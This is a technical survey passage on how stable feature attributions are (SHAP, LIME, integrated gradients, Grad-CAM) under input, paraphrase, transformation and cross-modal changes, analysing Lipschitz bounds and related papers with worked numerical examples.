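Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, analyse the two stages of these methods. The model first predicts with some features missing, and the method then combines these predictions into scores. Lin and colleagues assume that the model's output has a Lipschitz constant L over all possible inputs and never exceeds B in absolute value.

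For the first stage, the constant depends on what replaces a missing feature. If the replacement is a fixed reference value, or a random draw from the data that ignores the remaining features, the prediction keeps the constant L. Some versions instead draw values that are plausible given the remaining features. A small change in a remaining feature can then change the distribution of plausible values, so the constant rises to L + 2BK, where K measures how fast that distribution changes. K is 0 for independent features, and some datasets have no finite K. For two standardised Gaussian features, K is 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.0 at a correlation of 0.99. For a classifier with B = 1, the stronger correlation adds about 10 to the constant.

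In the second stage, SHAP gives each feature a weighted average of differences between two predictions. Each prediction changes by at most L × ‖x − x′‖, so each score changes by at most twice that. Over d features, the Euclidean distance between the two explanations is at most 2√d × L × ‖x − x′‖. The constant is the same for occlusion and half as large for RISE, which averages the predictions in which a feature is present. For LIME, the constant depends on the software implementation.

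Banzhaf values, which are like Shapley values but give equal weight to every set of other features, have a tighter bound than this argument suggests. A list of all 2^d partial predictions changes by at most 2^(d/2) × L × ‖x − x′‖. According to the norms that Lin and colleagues calculate, the Banzhaf formula shrinks any such change by a factor of at least 2^(d/2 − 1). The Banzhaf values therefore change by at most 2L × ‖x − x′‖, however many features there are.

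The SHAP bound can be very loose. For a linear model with 10 equally weighted features and L = 1, the true Lipschitz constant of the SHAP scores is 0.32, but the bound is 6.3. If a model outputs a probability, each score lies between −1 and 1, so two explanations can be at most 2√d apart. The bound improves on this only when L × ‖x − x′‖ is below 1, i.e. when the model's Lipschitz bound already rules out a change in output from 0 to 1.

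Finding L is also difficult. Lin and colleagues call their assumptions mild because most networks consist of Lipschitz layers, but a finite constant can still be very large. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* describes the constant as often intractable to compute and hard to approximate. Lin and colleagues found that training a model to be smoother made its attributions more robust. But a smoother model responds less to the differences between similar classes, which can reduce its accuracy.

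The same two stages apply when the model changes and the input stays the same, as when a hospital retrains its system. If the old and new models differ by at most 0.01 on every possible input, each SHAP score differs by at most 0.02. No such bound holds for gradients. Adding 0.01 sin(100x) to a model changes no output by more than 0.01, but it can change the gradient by 1.

"Every possible input" is a demanding condition because it includes the unrealistic inputs produced by removing features, such as a patient with the age of a child and the medical history of a pensioner. Two models can agree on all real patients but disagree on these artificial ones, and so receive different attributions. Attackers have exploited this to hide a model's reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP. Replacing removed features with plausible values avoids this problem, since the two models then only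 need to agree on realistic inputs. Plausible values protect better when the model changes, but worse when the input changes and the features are strongly correlated.

### Bounds that hold for most pairs of inputs

A single steep spot far from any real data can make L very large. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows the bound to fail for some pairs of inputs. An explanation method's "astuteness" is the probability that its explanations for two random inputs from the data that are within a distance r of each other differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. An astuteness of 0.95 means that the Lipschitz bound with constant λ holds for 95% of such pairs.

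They make the same allowance for the model, whose output must satisfy a Lipschitz bound with constant L for all but a fraction α of close pairs. For SHAP with Euclidean distances, they then derive an astuteness of at least 1 − β with λ = 2√d × L. Lin and colleagues' analysis gives the same constant, but without a failure rate. One can estimate α from data, which is an advantage over a global L. Similar results hold for RISE and for methods that remove one feature at a time.

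The difficulty is that β is at least as large as α and may be much larger. SHAP runs the model on inputs with some features set to zero, so the model has to be smooth on those inputs too. Khan and colleagues argue that β approaches α if such inputs are very rare in the data. But if they are rare, α contains almost no information about how the model behaves on them.

Suppose two features always lie between 1 and 2 in the data, and the model is f(x₁, x₂) = 1000 × x₁ × max(0, 1 − x₂). The output is 0 on every real data point, so the model is perfectly smooth there and α is 0. But when SHAP sets the second feature to zero, the output becomes 1000x₁. The scores are 500x₁ and −500x₁, and the explanation has a Lipschitz constant of about 707. The guarantee therefore requires checking the model separately on the inputs that SHAP creates. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a Lipschitz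 bound for all inputs, which makes L larger.

In their experiments, Khan and colleagues found that smoother models had more astute explanations with all three kinds of explanation method. On simulated data, SHAP explanations of neighbouring points differed widely in length and direction for an ordinary network. They were more similar after retraining with a penalty that limits the network's Lipschitz constant.

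### Whether the prediction survives added features

Lipschitz constants also appear in guarantees for the other sense of "stable", in which a prediction must hold when features are added to a selected set. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which a model is given only the quarter of a chest X-ray that SHAP ranks highest. Adding one small patch raises the predicted probability of pneumonia from 30% to 50%.

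Multiplicative smoothing prevents such jumps by changing the model. It randomly keeps each feature with probability λ, hides the rest, and averages the model's outputs over many of these masks. Revealing one more feature then affects the output only when the mask keeps that feature, so it changes any class probability by at most λ. If the top class leads the runner-up by g, adding any set of up to g/(2λ) features does not change the prediction. With g = 0.85 and λ = 1/8, the limit is 3.4, so the guarantee covers three features.

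The gap cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee never covers more than 1/(2λ) features, and it covers none if λ is above ½. Xue and colleagues divided each image into 64 patches in their experiments. With λ = 1/8, the guarantee covers at most four added patches, and even that requires the model to classify images with seven-eighths of the patches missing. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, more so for ResNet50 than for transformer models. The guarantee is also conservative, since attacks often failed to change the prediction until they had added up to half of the input. Computing the exact average takes little computation, because it needs only 64 coordinated masks, whereas independent masks would require 2^64.

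*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* drops the requirement that every addition preserve the prediction. Its "soft stability" is the fraction of possible additions, up to a given number of features, that do so. This fraction can be estimated by testing random additions on the original model, which avoids any loss of accuracy and requires no Lipschitz constant. About 740 tests estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of input size. On image models, LIME and SHAP had higher soft stability than gradient-based methods, while on a language model the methods were hard to distinguish.

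Sampling can miss rare failures. If 59 random additions all preserve the prediction, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of additions would change it. The paper counts this as certifying "hard" stability, but a single patch could still change the diagnosis. Mild smoothing, with λ of at least ½, raised the stability rates with little loss of accuracy.

Neither guarantee limits how much the selection can change when the input changes. A small change to the X-ray's pixels could make SHAP select a completely different quarter of the image, and both selections could be stable in this sense. An explanation that selects every feature is always stable, because there are no features left to add.

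## Changes that keep the meaning within one modality

A slightly brightened copy of an X-ray and a copy with a small tumour erased can be equally far from the original, so a Lipschitz bound on all nearby inputs sets the same limit on how much the explanation may change for each. Agarwal's bound for a single modality avoids this by covering only changes that preserve meaning.

### Agarwal's bound for one modality

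Suppose a model takes M kinds of input, x₁ to x_M. In the X-ray case M is 2, x₁ is the image and x₂ is the note. E_m is the explanation of modality m, such as the heatmap for the image. Someone replaces x_m with x′_m and leaves the other modalities alone. Agarwal's condition for intra-modal stability is

‖E_m(x₁, …, x_m, …, x_M) − E_m(x₁, …, x′_m, …, x_M)‖ ≤ L′_m × ‖x_m − x′_m‖

for every pair x_m and x′_m that has the same meaning and also satisfies ‖x_m − x′_m‖ ≤ η_m. Here η_m is the tolerance and L′_m is the Lipschitz constant. Each modality has its own values, because distances between images and distances between texts have different units. The norm on the left suits attributions, and Agarwal would replace it with another distance for concept scores or circuits.

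Agarwal gives synonyms and imperceptible changes to an image as examples of inputs with the same meaning, but no test for whether two inputs mean the same thing. The tolerance can't serve as one, because the distance between two texts often doesn't show whether their meanings match. To measure that distance, one usually converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects the contexts in which the word appears. "Belly" and "abdomen" mean the same thing but can be far apart because they appear in different kinds of writing, while "increased" and "decreased" can be close because they appear in similar sentences. Adding "no" to "evidence of pneumonia" reverses its meaning, but rewriting "cough and fever for three days" as "three-day history of fever with cough" preserves the meaning even though most of the words change.

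The bound doesn't apply to two synonyms that are further apart than η_m. A larger tolerance would include them, but the change the bound permits grows with the distance, so it would allow very different explanations for a pair that a reader considers identical.

Researchers often treat words as having the same meaning if their embeddings are close. *S-GBT* (2026), which presents a method for certifying that a text classifier's prediction stays the same under synonym swaps, defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a fixed Euclidean distance in embedding space. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) took replacement words from embeddings that had already been adjusted to bring synonyms closer together, but one altered headline still had "rumsfeld" replaced with "clinton".

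### A Lipschitz constant for text

A follow-up paper measures the input change by meaning instead. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, define a robustness constant for a text s as

k(s) = the largest value of d(A(s̃), A(s)) / d_s(s̃, s)

among altered texts s̃ that are close to s and receive the same predicted class. A(s) is the attribution, with one score per word. The numerator is d = (1 − r)/2, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two attributions, so it runs from 0 for perfectly correlated scores to 1 for exactly opposite ones. For the denominator, a sentence encoder turns each text into a single vector, and d_s is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The constant for an attribution method on a given model is the average of k(s) over a dataset, and a high value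 means unstable explanations.

One example is the sentence "press the delete key". Replacing "press" with "hit" lowered the correlation between the original and new attributions to −0.05, while the reported similarity between the sentences was 0.98. An older attack replaced "press" with "newspaper", which gave a correlation of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.8. The constants are 30 for "hit" and 1.1 for "newspaper". If the change in attributions were not divided by the distance between the sentences, "hit" would look less than three times as bad as "newspaper".

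Such small denominators make k imprecise. The rounded figures for "hit" give 0.525/0.02, or about 26. A similarity of 0.975 would give 21 and a similarity of 0.985 would give 35, so a small error by the sentence encoder can change k a lot. The constant is also on a different scale from the 2018 ratio. In the published formulas, d and d_s are each a quarter of the squared Euclidean distance between unit vectors, so k is the square of an ordinary Lipschitz ratio. A k of 30 corresponds to a ratio of about 5.5.

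Ivankay and colleagues tested six classifiers: a convolutional network, two recurrent networks (one with an attention layer) and the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The five datasets contained news articles, film reviews from two sources, Yelp reviews, and reliable and unreliable news. The attribution methods were saliency, integrated gradients and the model's own attention weights. For most combinations of classifier, dataset and method, the new search found constants 30% to 50% higher than the older attack did, averaged over different shares of replaced words. The explanations were therefore less stable than the older attack had suggested, and the new constants are still only lower bounds.

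They also tried a denominator based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. When d_s was the relative increase in perplexity, the new constants were 50% to 150% higher than the older attack's. But this quantity isn't a distance, since it is negative when the altered text is more fluent than the original. It doesn't measure meaning either, because "no evidence of pneumonia" is as fluent as its opposite.

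Sentence encoders can also give high similarity scores to texts that differ in meaning. In another example, "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" became "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers", with a similarity of 0.97 and a k of 14.9. Both headlines are about American football and the classifier labelled both "Sports", but they don't mean the same thing. Some change in the attribution is therefore justified, and part of the constant reflects a real difference between the texts.

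### When the paraphrase has different words

Ivankay and colleagues only swapped words, but most real paraphrases also add, remove and reorder them. For example, the paraphrases that *Hallucination-R1* (2026) generates to test factual consistency tend to be longer than the originals. When the lengths differ, the attributions have different numbers of scores, so one cannot be subtracted from the other.

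Comparing attributions position by position can mislead even when the texts have equal length. The two versions of the clinician's note both have six words, if "three-day" counts as one. Suppose the attribution for the original is 0.6 for "cough", 0.3 for "fever", 0.1 for "days" and 0 for the rest. If the attribution for the reworded note assigns the same values to the same symptoms and duration, the explanation hasn't changed in any way that matters. But "cough" is now the last word instead of the first, and the distance between the attributions is 0.82. Conversely, an attribution that moved the 0.6 from "cough" to "three-day" and the 0.3 from "fever" to "of" could have a distance of 0.

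*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* avoids the problem of differing lengths by forbidding insertions and deletions. This rules out most ways people rephrase things. Even a one-word swap can change the length, because language models split unusual words into pieces. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, merge the pieces back into words. They considered averaging the pieces' scores but kept the score with the largest absolute value, because positive and negative scores can cancel out in an average.

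Giving a word the score of its piece with the largest absolute value can itself create instability. If a word's two pieces score 0.50 and −0.49, the word gets 0.50. If the scores shift to 0.49 and −0.50, the word gets −0.50, so a change of 0.01 in each piece's score changes the word's score by 1. Adding the pieces' scores would avoid this jump and suit integrated gradients and SHAP, whose scores are meant to add up to a change in the model's output.

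Another solution is to pair each word with its counterpart. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) shows that some standard measures are extremely sensitive to synonym swaps, and adjusts them for how close in meaning the paired words are. When a word drops out of a shortened explanation, the related paper *Quantifying True Robustness* (2025) maps it to nothing and applies a penalty. Both papers assume single-word swaps, where the pairing is known. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, go further by matching corresponding words in active and passive versions of a sentence before they correlate the scores. For freer paraphrases, someone must decide what to do with a word like "history", which has no counterpart in the original note. Treating the missing counterpart as a word with score 0 is reasonable,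 but then an explanation that spreads credit over filler words looks less stable in longer paraphrases.

Scoring larger units removes the difficulty. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) attributes safety failures in chatbot conversations to individual turns, and rewording a turn leaves the number of turns unchanged. After every user turn was independently paraphrased, the method often ranked the turns differently, with a mean rank correlation of only 0.419 between the original and new scores. It was about as good as before at recognising harmless conversations, since the rate of false attribution in conversations without any real evidence went from 26.6% to 27.0%. Larger units give less detail, because a turn's score doesn't show which of its words mattered.

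*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrasing reduced the consistency of SHAP explanations for BERT by 11% to 14%. The paraphrases replace about 20% of words with synonyms from a dictionary database. The consistency score is the average cosine similarity between the explanations of different texts with the same label, such as two unrelated positive film reviews, not between the explanations of a text and its own paraphrase. For one set of film reviews, the score fell from 0.110 to 0.095 after paraphrasing. The third word of one review has nothing to do with the third word of another, so a low score is unsurprising, and the decrease doesn't measure how much any single explanation changed.

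### Whether a heatmap should rotate with the picture

Rotating a photograph of a dog by 90 degrees changes almost every pixel, so a small tolerance excludes the original and rotated photographs from comparison even though they show the same dog. If the tolerance is large enough to include them, Agarwal's bound limits the pixel-by-pixel difference between their heatmaps. The explanation then counts as unstable if the heatmap follows the dog to its new position, and as perfectly stable if it keeps highlighting the old one.

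In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) study models whose output provably stays the same under a set G of transformations, such as rotations or shifts. They measure two properties of an explanation e at an input x.

- Invariance is the average similarity between e(gx) and e(x) over all transformations g in G.
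- Equivariance is the average similarity between e(gx) and g·e(x), the original explanation after the same transformation.

For numerical explanations, similarity is measured by the cosine, so a perfect score is 1. Suppose a signal has four points with the attribution (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), and shifting it one step to the right changes the attribution to (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0). The equivariance is then 1 and the invariance is 0.11. Heatmaps should be equivariant because they refer to places in the input. Since a rotated image of a dog still shows a dog, concept scores should be invariant. Explanations that list the most influential training examples should also be invariant.

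These requirements are stricter than a Lipschitz bound in that they allow no change beyond the matching rotation or shift, however far apart the two inputs are. But the scores are averages, so they can obscure a single bad case that would show up in a Lipschitz constant.

For some methods, equivariance follows from the model's invariance. A quarter turn only moves pixels around, so a permutation matrix P can represent it. If f(Px) = f(x) for every x, differentiating both sides gives ∇f(Px) = P∇f(x), so the gradient heatmap turns with the picture. Integrated gradients inherits this property if its reference input looks the same after the turn, as a black image does. The argument fails for a 45-degree turn, which requires interpolating between pixels, so Crabbé and van der Schaar used only quarter turns and reflections for their photographs.

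Their experiments covered heartbeat recordings, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, film reviews, and images of clothes and other objects. Each dataset had its own transformations, such as shifting a heartbeat in time or listing a molecule's atoms in another order. Several methods gave inconsistent explanations even though the model's output was exactly the same. Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients using random reference inputs, produced cosine similarities between 0.06 and 0.21 for five selected clothing images. Some of this inconsistency is probably because the random references change between runs. Averaging an explanation over all transformations makes it perfectly invariant, but the result then describes the whole family of rotated or shifted inputs instead of the user's specific input.

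The guarantees also require the model to be exactly invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained image networks that were only approximately invariant. The outputs stayed almost invariant throughout training, but the equivariance of the gradients fell sharply. The sine example shows the same gap between steady outputs and unsteady gradients. For networks trained on one photograph collection and tested on another, the average equivariance, measured as a cosine, was 0.87 for integrated gradients (an angle of about 30 degrees) and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP.

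Explanations that survive small random changes also tend to survive shifts, but the relationship is moderate at best. Crabbé and van der Schaar measured it on 1,000 heartbeat recordings by correlating equivariance with max-sensitivity. The correlation was −0.62 for integrated gradients, −0.48 for Gradient SHAP, and between −0.38 and −0.23 for three methods that remove or shuffle features. A negative correlation is expected because high sensitivity and low equivariance are both bad. Depending on the method, one measure accounts for between about 5% and 38% of the variation in the other. Noise in the sampled max-sensitivity may have weakened the correlations somewhat. Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend using both measures.

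Whether a transformation preserves meaning depends on the task. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and mirroring a chest X-ray makes the heart appear on the wrong side, as it does in patients with a real medical condition.

### Which pairs should count

Researchers disagree about which pairs of inputs a stability test should include, and the choice determines whether a changed explanation is attributed to the explanation method or to the model. Agarwal's definition uses pairs that mean the same thing to people. Ivankay et al. and Sinha et al. require small changes that leave the predicted class the same, and the attribution benchmark FASS also filters out pairs whose prediction changed. *Rethinking Robustness* proposes using pairs that are similar according to the model itself.

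| Pairs in the test | Counted as a fault of the explanation | Treated as a fault of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning to people | Any excessive change, even if the model's answer changed too | Nothing, unless someone checks the answers separately |
| Same predicted class | An excessive change while the class stays the same, even if the meaning or the confidence changed | A changed class, which removes the pair from the test |
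| Similar to the model | An excessive change while the model's score stays close | A large change in the score, which removes the pair from the test |

Requiring similar explanations for inputs with the same meaning matches what users care about, but it can penalize an accurate explanation. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked MedGemma-4B "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray. It answered yes to the first question and, by a narrow margin, no to the second. One internal feature rose from 0 to 268 between the two questions. Cancelling that rise restored the "yes" and reversed 28% of the shift in the model's preference. An explanation that accurately reported this feature would change enough between the two questions to violate a tight intra-modal bound.

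The remedy in such a case is to change the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained a small add-on to the network and reduced the share of flipped answers from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 questions. Rewarding consistency alone made the model answer "yes" to everything, so they rewarded accuracy as well.

Filtering on the predicted class removes the flipped answers, but the model's confidence can still change a lot within a class. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick". The classifier labels both negative, but its confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57. The attribution changes a lot, and it probably should, because the prediction has almost flipped. The filter also hides bad models, because a model that flips on half of all paraphrases can still get an excellent score for explanation stability on the other half.

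Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether the model or the explanation method causes fragile explanations, so they included a version of BERT trained to resist attacks on its predictions. They still found small word changes that altered its explanations. Across their experiments, changing fewer than 10% of the words lowered the rank correlation between attributions by more than 20%. A model with more robust predictions doesn't necessarily have stable explanations, although these results don't show whether its internal computation changed.

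*Rethinking Robustness* tries to separate the two kinds of fault. It counts an image as similar to the original if the model's raw score for the predicted class differs by at most δ and the images are within a Euclidean distance ρ. It then averages the change in the attribution over such images. To produce them, it trains a separate generator network for each original image, on copies of that image. Adding random noise is a poor substitute because the model may treat noisy images differently. In one example, the model misclassified about half of the copies with noise of at most 0.05 per pixel, although they looked much the same as the original.

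The experiments compared a well-trained and a badly trained model on each of three image datasets, including chest X-rays. The new measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both models, but ordinary sensitivity did not. On small photographs, ordinary sensitivity ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained model and fourth for the badly trained one. The paper concludes that its measure reveals weaknesses in the attribution method rather than in the network.

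A consistent ranking is weak evidence for this. The measure, as defined, doesn't rescale attributions, so a method whose attributions are ten times larger gets a result ten times worse with any model. Such differences in scale could keep the order the same regardless of stability. The similarity condition is also loose. The paper shows images with δ = 5. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's score divides its odds by about 148, which would reduce a confidence of 99.9% to 87%. Even identical class scores can come from different computations, which is why Agarwal and colleagues had proposed dividing by the change in the model's internal activations.

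Internal activations could also provide a stricter test of whether two inputs are similar to the model. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) separates the directions in a language model's internal representation that vary between paraphrases from those that vary when the meaning changes. If a paraphrase moves the representation only along the first set, the model has arguably treated it as a paraphrase, and there is a good case for blaming the explanation method if the explanation changes. If the paraphrase also moves the representation along the second set, the model has treated the rewording as a change in meaning, and a faithful explanation may have to change too.

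## Changes in one modality and the explanation of another

Agarwal's second bound covers cases the intra-modal bound leaves out, such as the X-ray example, where rewording the note moved the heatmap on the image.

### The bound and its matrix of constants

Let m and n be two different modalities. Someone adds a small perturbation δ to modality m and leaves the rest of the input alone. Agarwal's condition for cross-modal stability is

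‖E_n(x₁, …, x_m + δ, …, x_M) − E_n(x₁, …, x_m, …, x_M)‖ ≤ L_nm × ‖δ‖

for every δ no longer than a tolerance ε_nm. The first index names the modality whose explanation one compares, and the second names the modality that changes.

This condition applies to every small perturbation, whether or not it preserves meaning. The model's caption stays the same in Agarwal's dog-and-bicycle example, but the inequality doesn't require an unchanged caption.

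A model with M modalities has M(M − 1) cross-modal constants, so a model that reads an X-ray, a note and a table of vital signs has six. Together with the intra-modal constants, they form a square matrix. The matrix for the X-ray and the note alone looks like this.

| Explanation | The X-ray changes | The note changes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap on the X-ray | Intra-modal constant | Cross-modal constant (the moving heatmap) |
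| Scores for the note's words | Cross-modal constant | Intra-modal constant |

When several modalities change at once, the bounds given by the constants in a row add up. Suppose the heatmap's row is 2 for the X-ray and 0.5 for the note. Someone brightens the X-ray by a distance of 0.1, which preserves its meaning, and edits the note by a distance of 0.4. The heatmap then changes by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, provided that the cross-modal bound also holds for the brightened X-ray. The two constants have different units, so a larger constant doesn't by itself mean a less stable explanation.

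Agarwal first defines each explanation E_m as a function of the model and x_m alone, which doesn't quite fit the inequality. Under that definition, editing the note cannot affect the explanation of the X-ray, so the left-hand side is always 0 and the bound holds trivially with a constant of 0. The inequality is informative only if E_n depends on the whole input, as Agarwal's notation in the inequality implies.

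One can easily make a heatmap depend on the X-ray alone by replacing the note with blank text before computing it. The heatmap would have perfect cross-modal stability, but it would describe how the model behaves without a note. Agarwal's paper argues against explaining modalities in isolation, so this can hardly be the intended reading. Many common heatmaps depend on the text anyway. Grad-CAM, for example, uses the gradient of an output that the model computed from both the X-ray and the note.

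### What the constant measures for gradients

For example, suppose a model has one number per modality, f(x, y) = 3xy, and the explanation of x is the gradient ∂f/∂x = 3y. The explanation is 3 at y = 1 and 3.3 at y = 1.1, so a change of 0.1 in y changes the explanation of x by 0.3, a ratio of 3.

This ratio is the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y, the rate at which the gradient for x changes as y changes. For a general model, a small step δ in y changes the gradient for x by about ∂²f/∂x∂y × δ, so the cross-modal constant is the largest absolute value of the mixed derivative in the neighbourhood. When each modality has many features, the constant is the largest factor by which the Hessian block linking the two modalities stretches a vector.

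An additive model has the form f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y). Its gradient with respect to x is g′(x), which doesn't depend on y, so the gradient's Lipschitz constant with respect to y is 0 however steep g and h are.

For gradients, the cross-modal constant measures interaction, or how much the effect of one modality depends on the other. Suppose a regulator required a constant of at most 1 for the product model. When y rises from 1 to 2, the true gradient for x rises from 3 to 6, but an explanation that starts at 3 could rise only to 4. Any explanation that meets the requirement therefore gives the wrong gradient somewhere. A very low cross-modal constant rules out accurate explanations of a model that really combines its inputs. For example, if a question about an X-ray changes from "left lung" to "right lung", the heatmap should move to the other side of the chest.

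Redundant inputs also interact. In the model f(x, y) = x + y − xy, with both inputs between 0 and 1, either input alone can raise the output to 1. The gradient for x is 1 − y, which falls from 1 when y is 0 to 0 when y is 1, where the output is 1 whatever x is. The gradient's Lipschitz constant with respect to y is therefore 1. A model that could recognise pneumonia from either the note or the X-ray would behave similarly, and its image gradient should shrink as the note becomes conclusive.

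Whether a model is additive depends on the scale of its output. If the log-odds are x + y, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−x−y)), and its mixed derivative reaches about 0.096 in magnitude where the probability is near 0.21 or 0.79. The model's Lipschitz constant is therefore 0 for explanations of the log-odds but positive for explanations of the probability.

Gradient constants are the same in both directions, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Other methods lack this symmetry. In the product model, integrated gradients with the reference (0, 0) gives x and y a score of 1.5xy each. At x = 2 and y = 1, the score for x changes by 3 per unit of y, and the score for y changes by 1.5 per unit of x.

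For models like CLIP, a cross-modal bound is easier to prove than an intra-modal one. CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image, turns the image into a vector u and the caption into a vector v, both of length 1, and returns their dot product. The image encoder does not take the caption as input. The score's gradient with respect to u is v, so a caption edit changes this gradient by exactly the distance it moves v. Passing v back through the image encoder gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. If the encoder stretches small changes to this image by a factor of at most K, the edit changes the pixel gradient by at most K times the distance v moves. If the text encoder has Lipschitz constant K′, the cross-modal constant is at most K × K′.

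This argument doesn't require second derivatives, so it works even for networks that use max(0, x), where the intra-modal constant of the gradient may be infinite. But the argument doesn't extend to models that process image and text together in the same layers. For example, the gradient of max(0, x + y) with respect to x jumps from 0 to 1 as y crosses −x, so the model has no finite cross-modal constant near that point.

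### The demand that explanations respond to removal

Agarwal also requires explanations to reflect how much the model relies on each modality, and calls this property Granger modality influence. To measure reliance on modality m, one replaces it with a neutral reference, such as a blank image or empty text, and records the change in the output, Δf. The explanation must then change by at least α × Δf − β, for some constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0.

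The paper is inconsistent about which explanation has to change. Its abstract describes removing one modality and measuring the change in the explanation of another, but its formula measures the change in the explanation of the removed modality, m.

The abstract's version pulls against cross-modal stability. Removing the note must change the heatmap by at least α × Δf − β. If the cross-modal bound holds all the way to a blank note, the heatmap can change by at most L × D, where D is the distance between the note and the blank. An explanation can meet both conditions only if

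L ≥ (α × Δf − β) / D.

Suppose removing the note lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.9 to 0.3, the blank is at a distance of 10, α is 1 and β is 0.1. The heatmap then has to change by at least 0.5, so L must be at least 0.05. An L of 0.02 would allow a change of only 0.2. For f(x, y) = 3xy at (1, 1), with a reference of 0, α = 1 and β = 0, the minimum L is 3, which is the Lipschitz constant of the true gradient.

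A small tolerance doesn't necessarily remove the conflict. If the same constant applies at every input, one can move from the note's embedding to the blank in steps shorter than the tolerance, and the permitted changes still add up to L × D. The conflict disappears only if the constant may be larger somewhere on that path.

Agarwal requires only that suitable constants exist, which is a very weak condition for a classifier. A probability can change by at most 1, so with β = α the required change is never positive and every explanation method passes. The requirements conflict only once specific values are chosen for the constants.

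A correct explanation of an additive model can also fail the abstract's version of the test. For f(x, y) = x + y, removing y from the input (1, 1) lowers the output from 2 to 1, but the gradient for x correctly stays at 1, so this explanation fails when β is small.

The formula's version is probably the intended one, because Agarwal then says that the importance signal for m itself must adjust. This version doesn't conflict with the cross-modal bound, since the two conditions apply to different explanations. It suits some methods better than others. Integrated gradients with the blank as the reference gives every removed feature a score of 0, so in the additive example the score for y falls from 1 to 0, matching the fall in the output. The plain gradient for y is 1 before and after the removal, so it again fails the condition if β is small.

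Agarwal adds in prose that if removal barely changes the output, the explanation should barely change either. The inequality doesn't enforce this, because it sets only a minimum for the change in the explanation. Such a rule would be questionable because inputs can be redundant. In f(x, y) = x + y − xy at (1, 1), removing y leaves the output at 1, but integrated gradients gives x and y half the credit each, so the score for y falls from 0.5 to 0.

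### Experiments that remove a modality or part of it

Most recent experiments on image-text models delete or mask parts of the input, which is a much larger change than the bound has in view. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, split a prediction into an image part, a text part and an interaction. Their method searches for an edited image and an edited text that together change the prediction. It then computes the log-odds of the original prediction for the four combinations of original and edited inputs. The interaction is

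f(original image, original text) − f(original image, edited text) − f(edited image, original text) + f(edited image, edited text).

For f(x, y) = 3xy, an original input of (1, 1) and an edited input of (0, 0), the interaction is f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3. For an additive model, it is always 0. The interaction equals the integral of the mixed derivative over the region between the original and edited inputs. If the gradient has the cross-modal constant L throughout that region, the interaction cannot exceed L times the size of the image edit times the size of the text edit.

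Hasić and colleagues also tested how the three parts respond to corruption. They used two classifiers built on the language model Gemma-3-4B, one for synthetic pairs of a handwritten digit and a text record, and one for the chest X-ray studies in the OpenI collection. They replaced 0% to 100% of the image with the background value, in steps of 10 percentage points, and masked the text in the same steps. The corrupted modality's share of the attribution fell towards 0, the interaction's share also fell, and the intact modality's share rose.

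This shows that the explanation of one modality responds to damage in another, but the result for a completely blank modality was certain in advance. A blank modality is the same in all four combinations, so its own part and the interaction are 0 by construction. The shares also have to sum to 100%. If the image contributes 2 and the text 3 to the log-odds of an additive model, the image's share is 40%. Halving the text's contribution raises that share to 57%, although the image contributes as much as before. Hasić and colleagues treat the result as evidence of sensitivity to corruption, not of faithfulness.

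Another of their experiments used much smaller changes to the image. They stamped a hospital marker on 6% of the OpenI X-rays and trained a classifier that learned to treat it as a sign of abnormality. The text's average share was 71.7% for inputs without a planted marker and 15.7% for inputs where the classifier followed it. On the digits, the text's share was 41.2% without a marker and 15.2% with a marker of 3 by 3 pixels. The groups contained different inputs, at most 15 each, so the figures don't measure how much any single explanation changed. Still, they show that a small change in the image can legitimately change the explanation of the text greatly, because the model had switched to relying on the marker. Agarwal's inequality has no exception for such cases, so a tight cross-modal bound would count the correct explanation as unstable.

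Interaction can account for a large share of the attribution on real questions. Hasić and colleagues applied their method to 47 dermatology cases through the commercial interface of Qwen3.8 Omni Flash and found that interaction accounted for 28% to 38% of the attribution, depending on the length of the case description.

In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) turn the same four-way comparison into a score for explanation methods. They use an explanation's ranking of image patches and words by importance to mask the highest-ranked patches alone, the highest-ranked words alone, and both together, and then compute the interaction. They repeat this for growing shares of the input, do the same in reverse from a fully masked input, and average the results.

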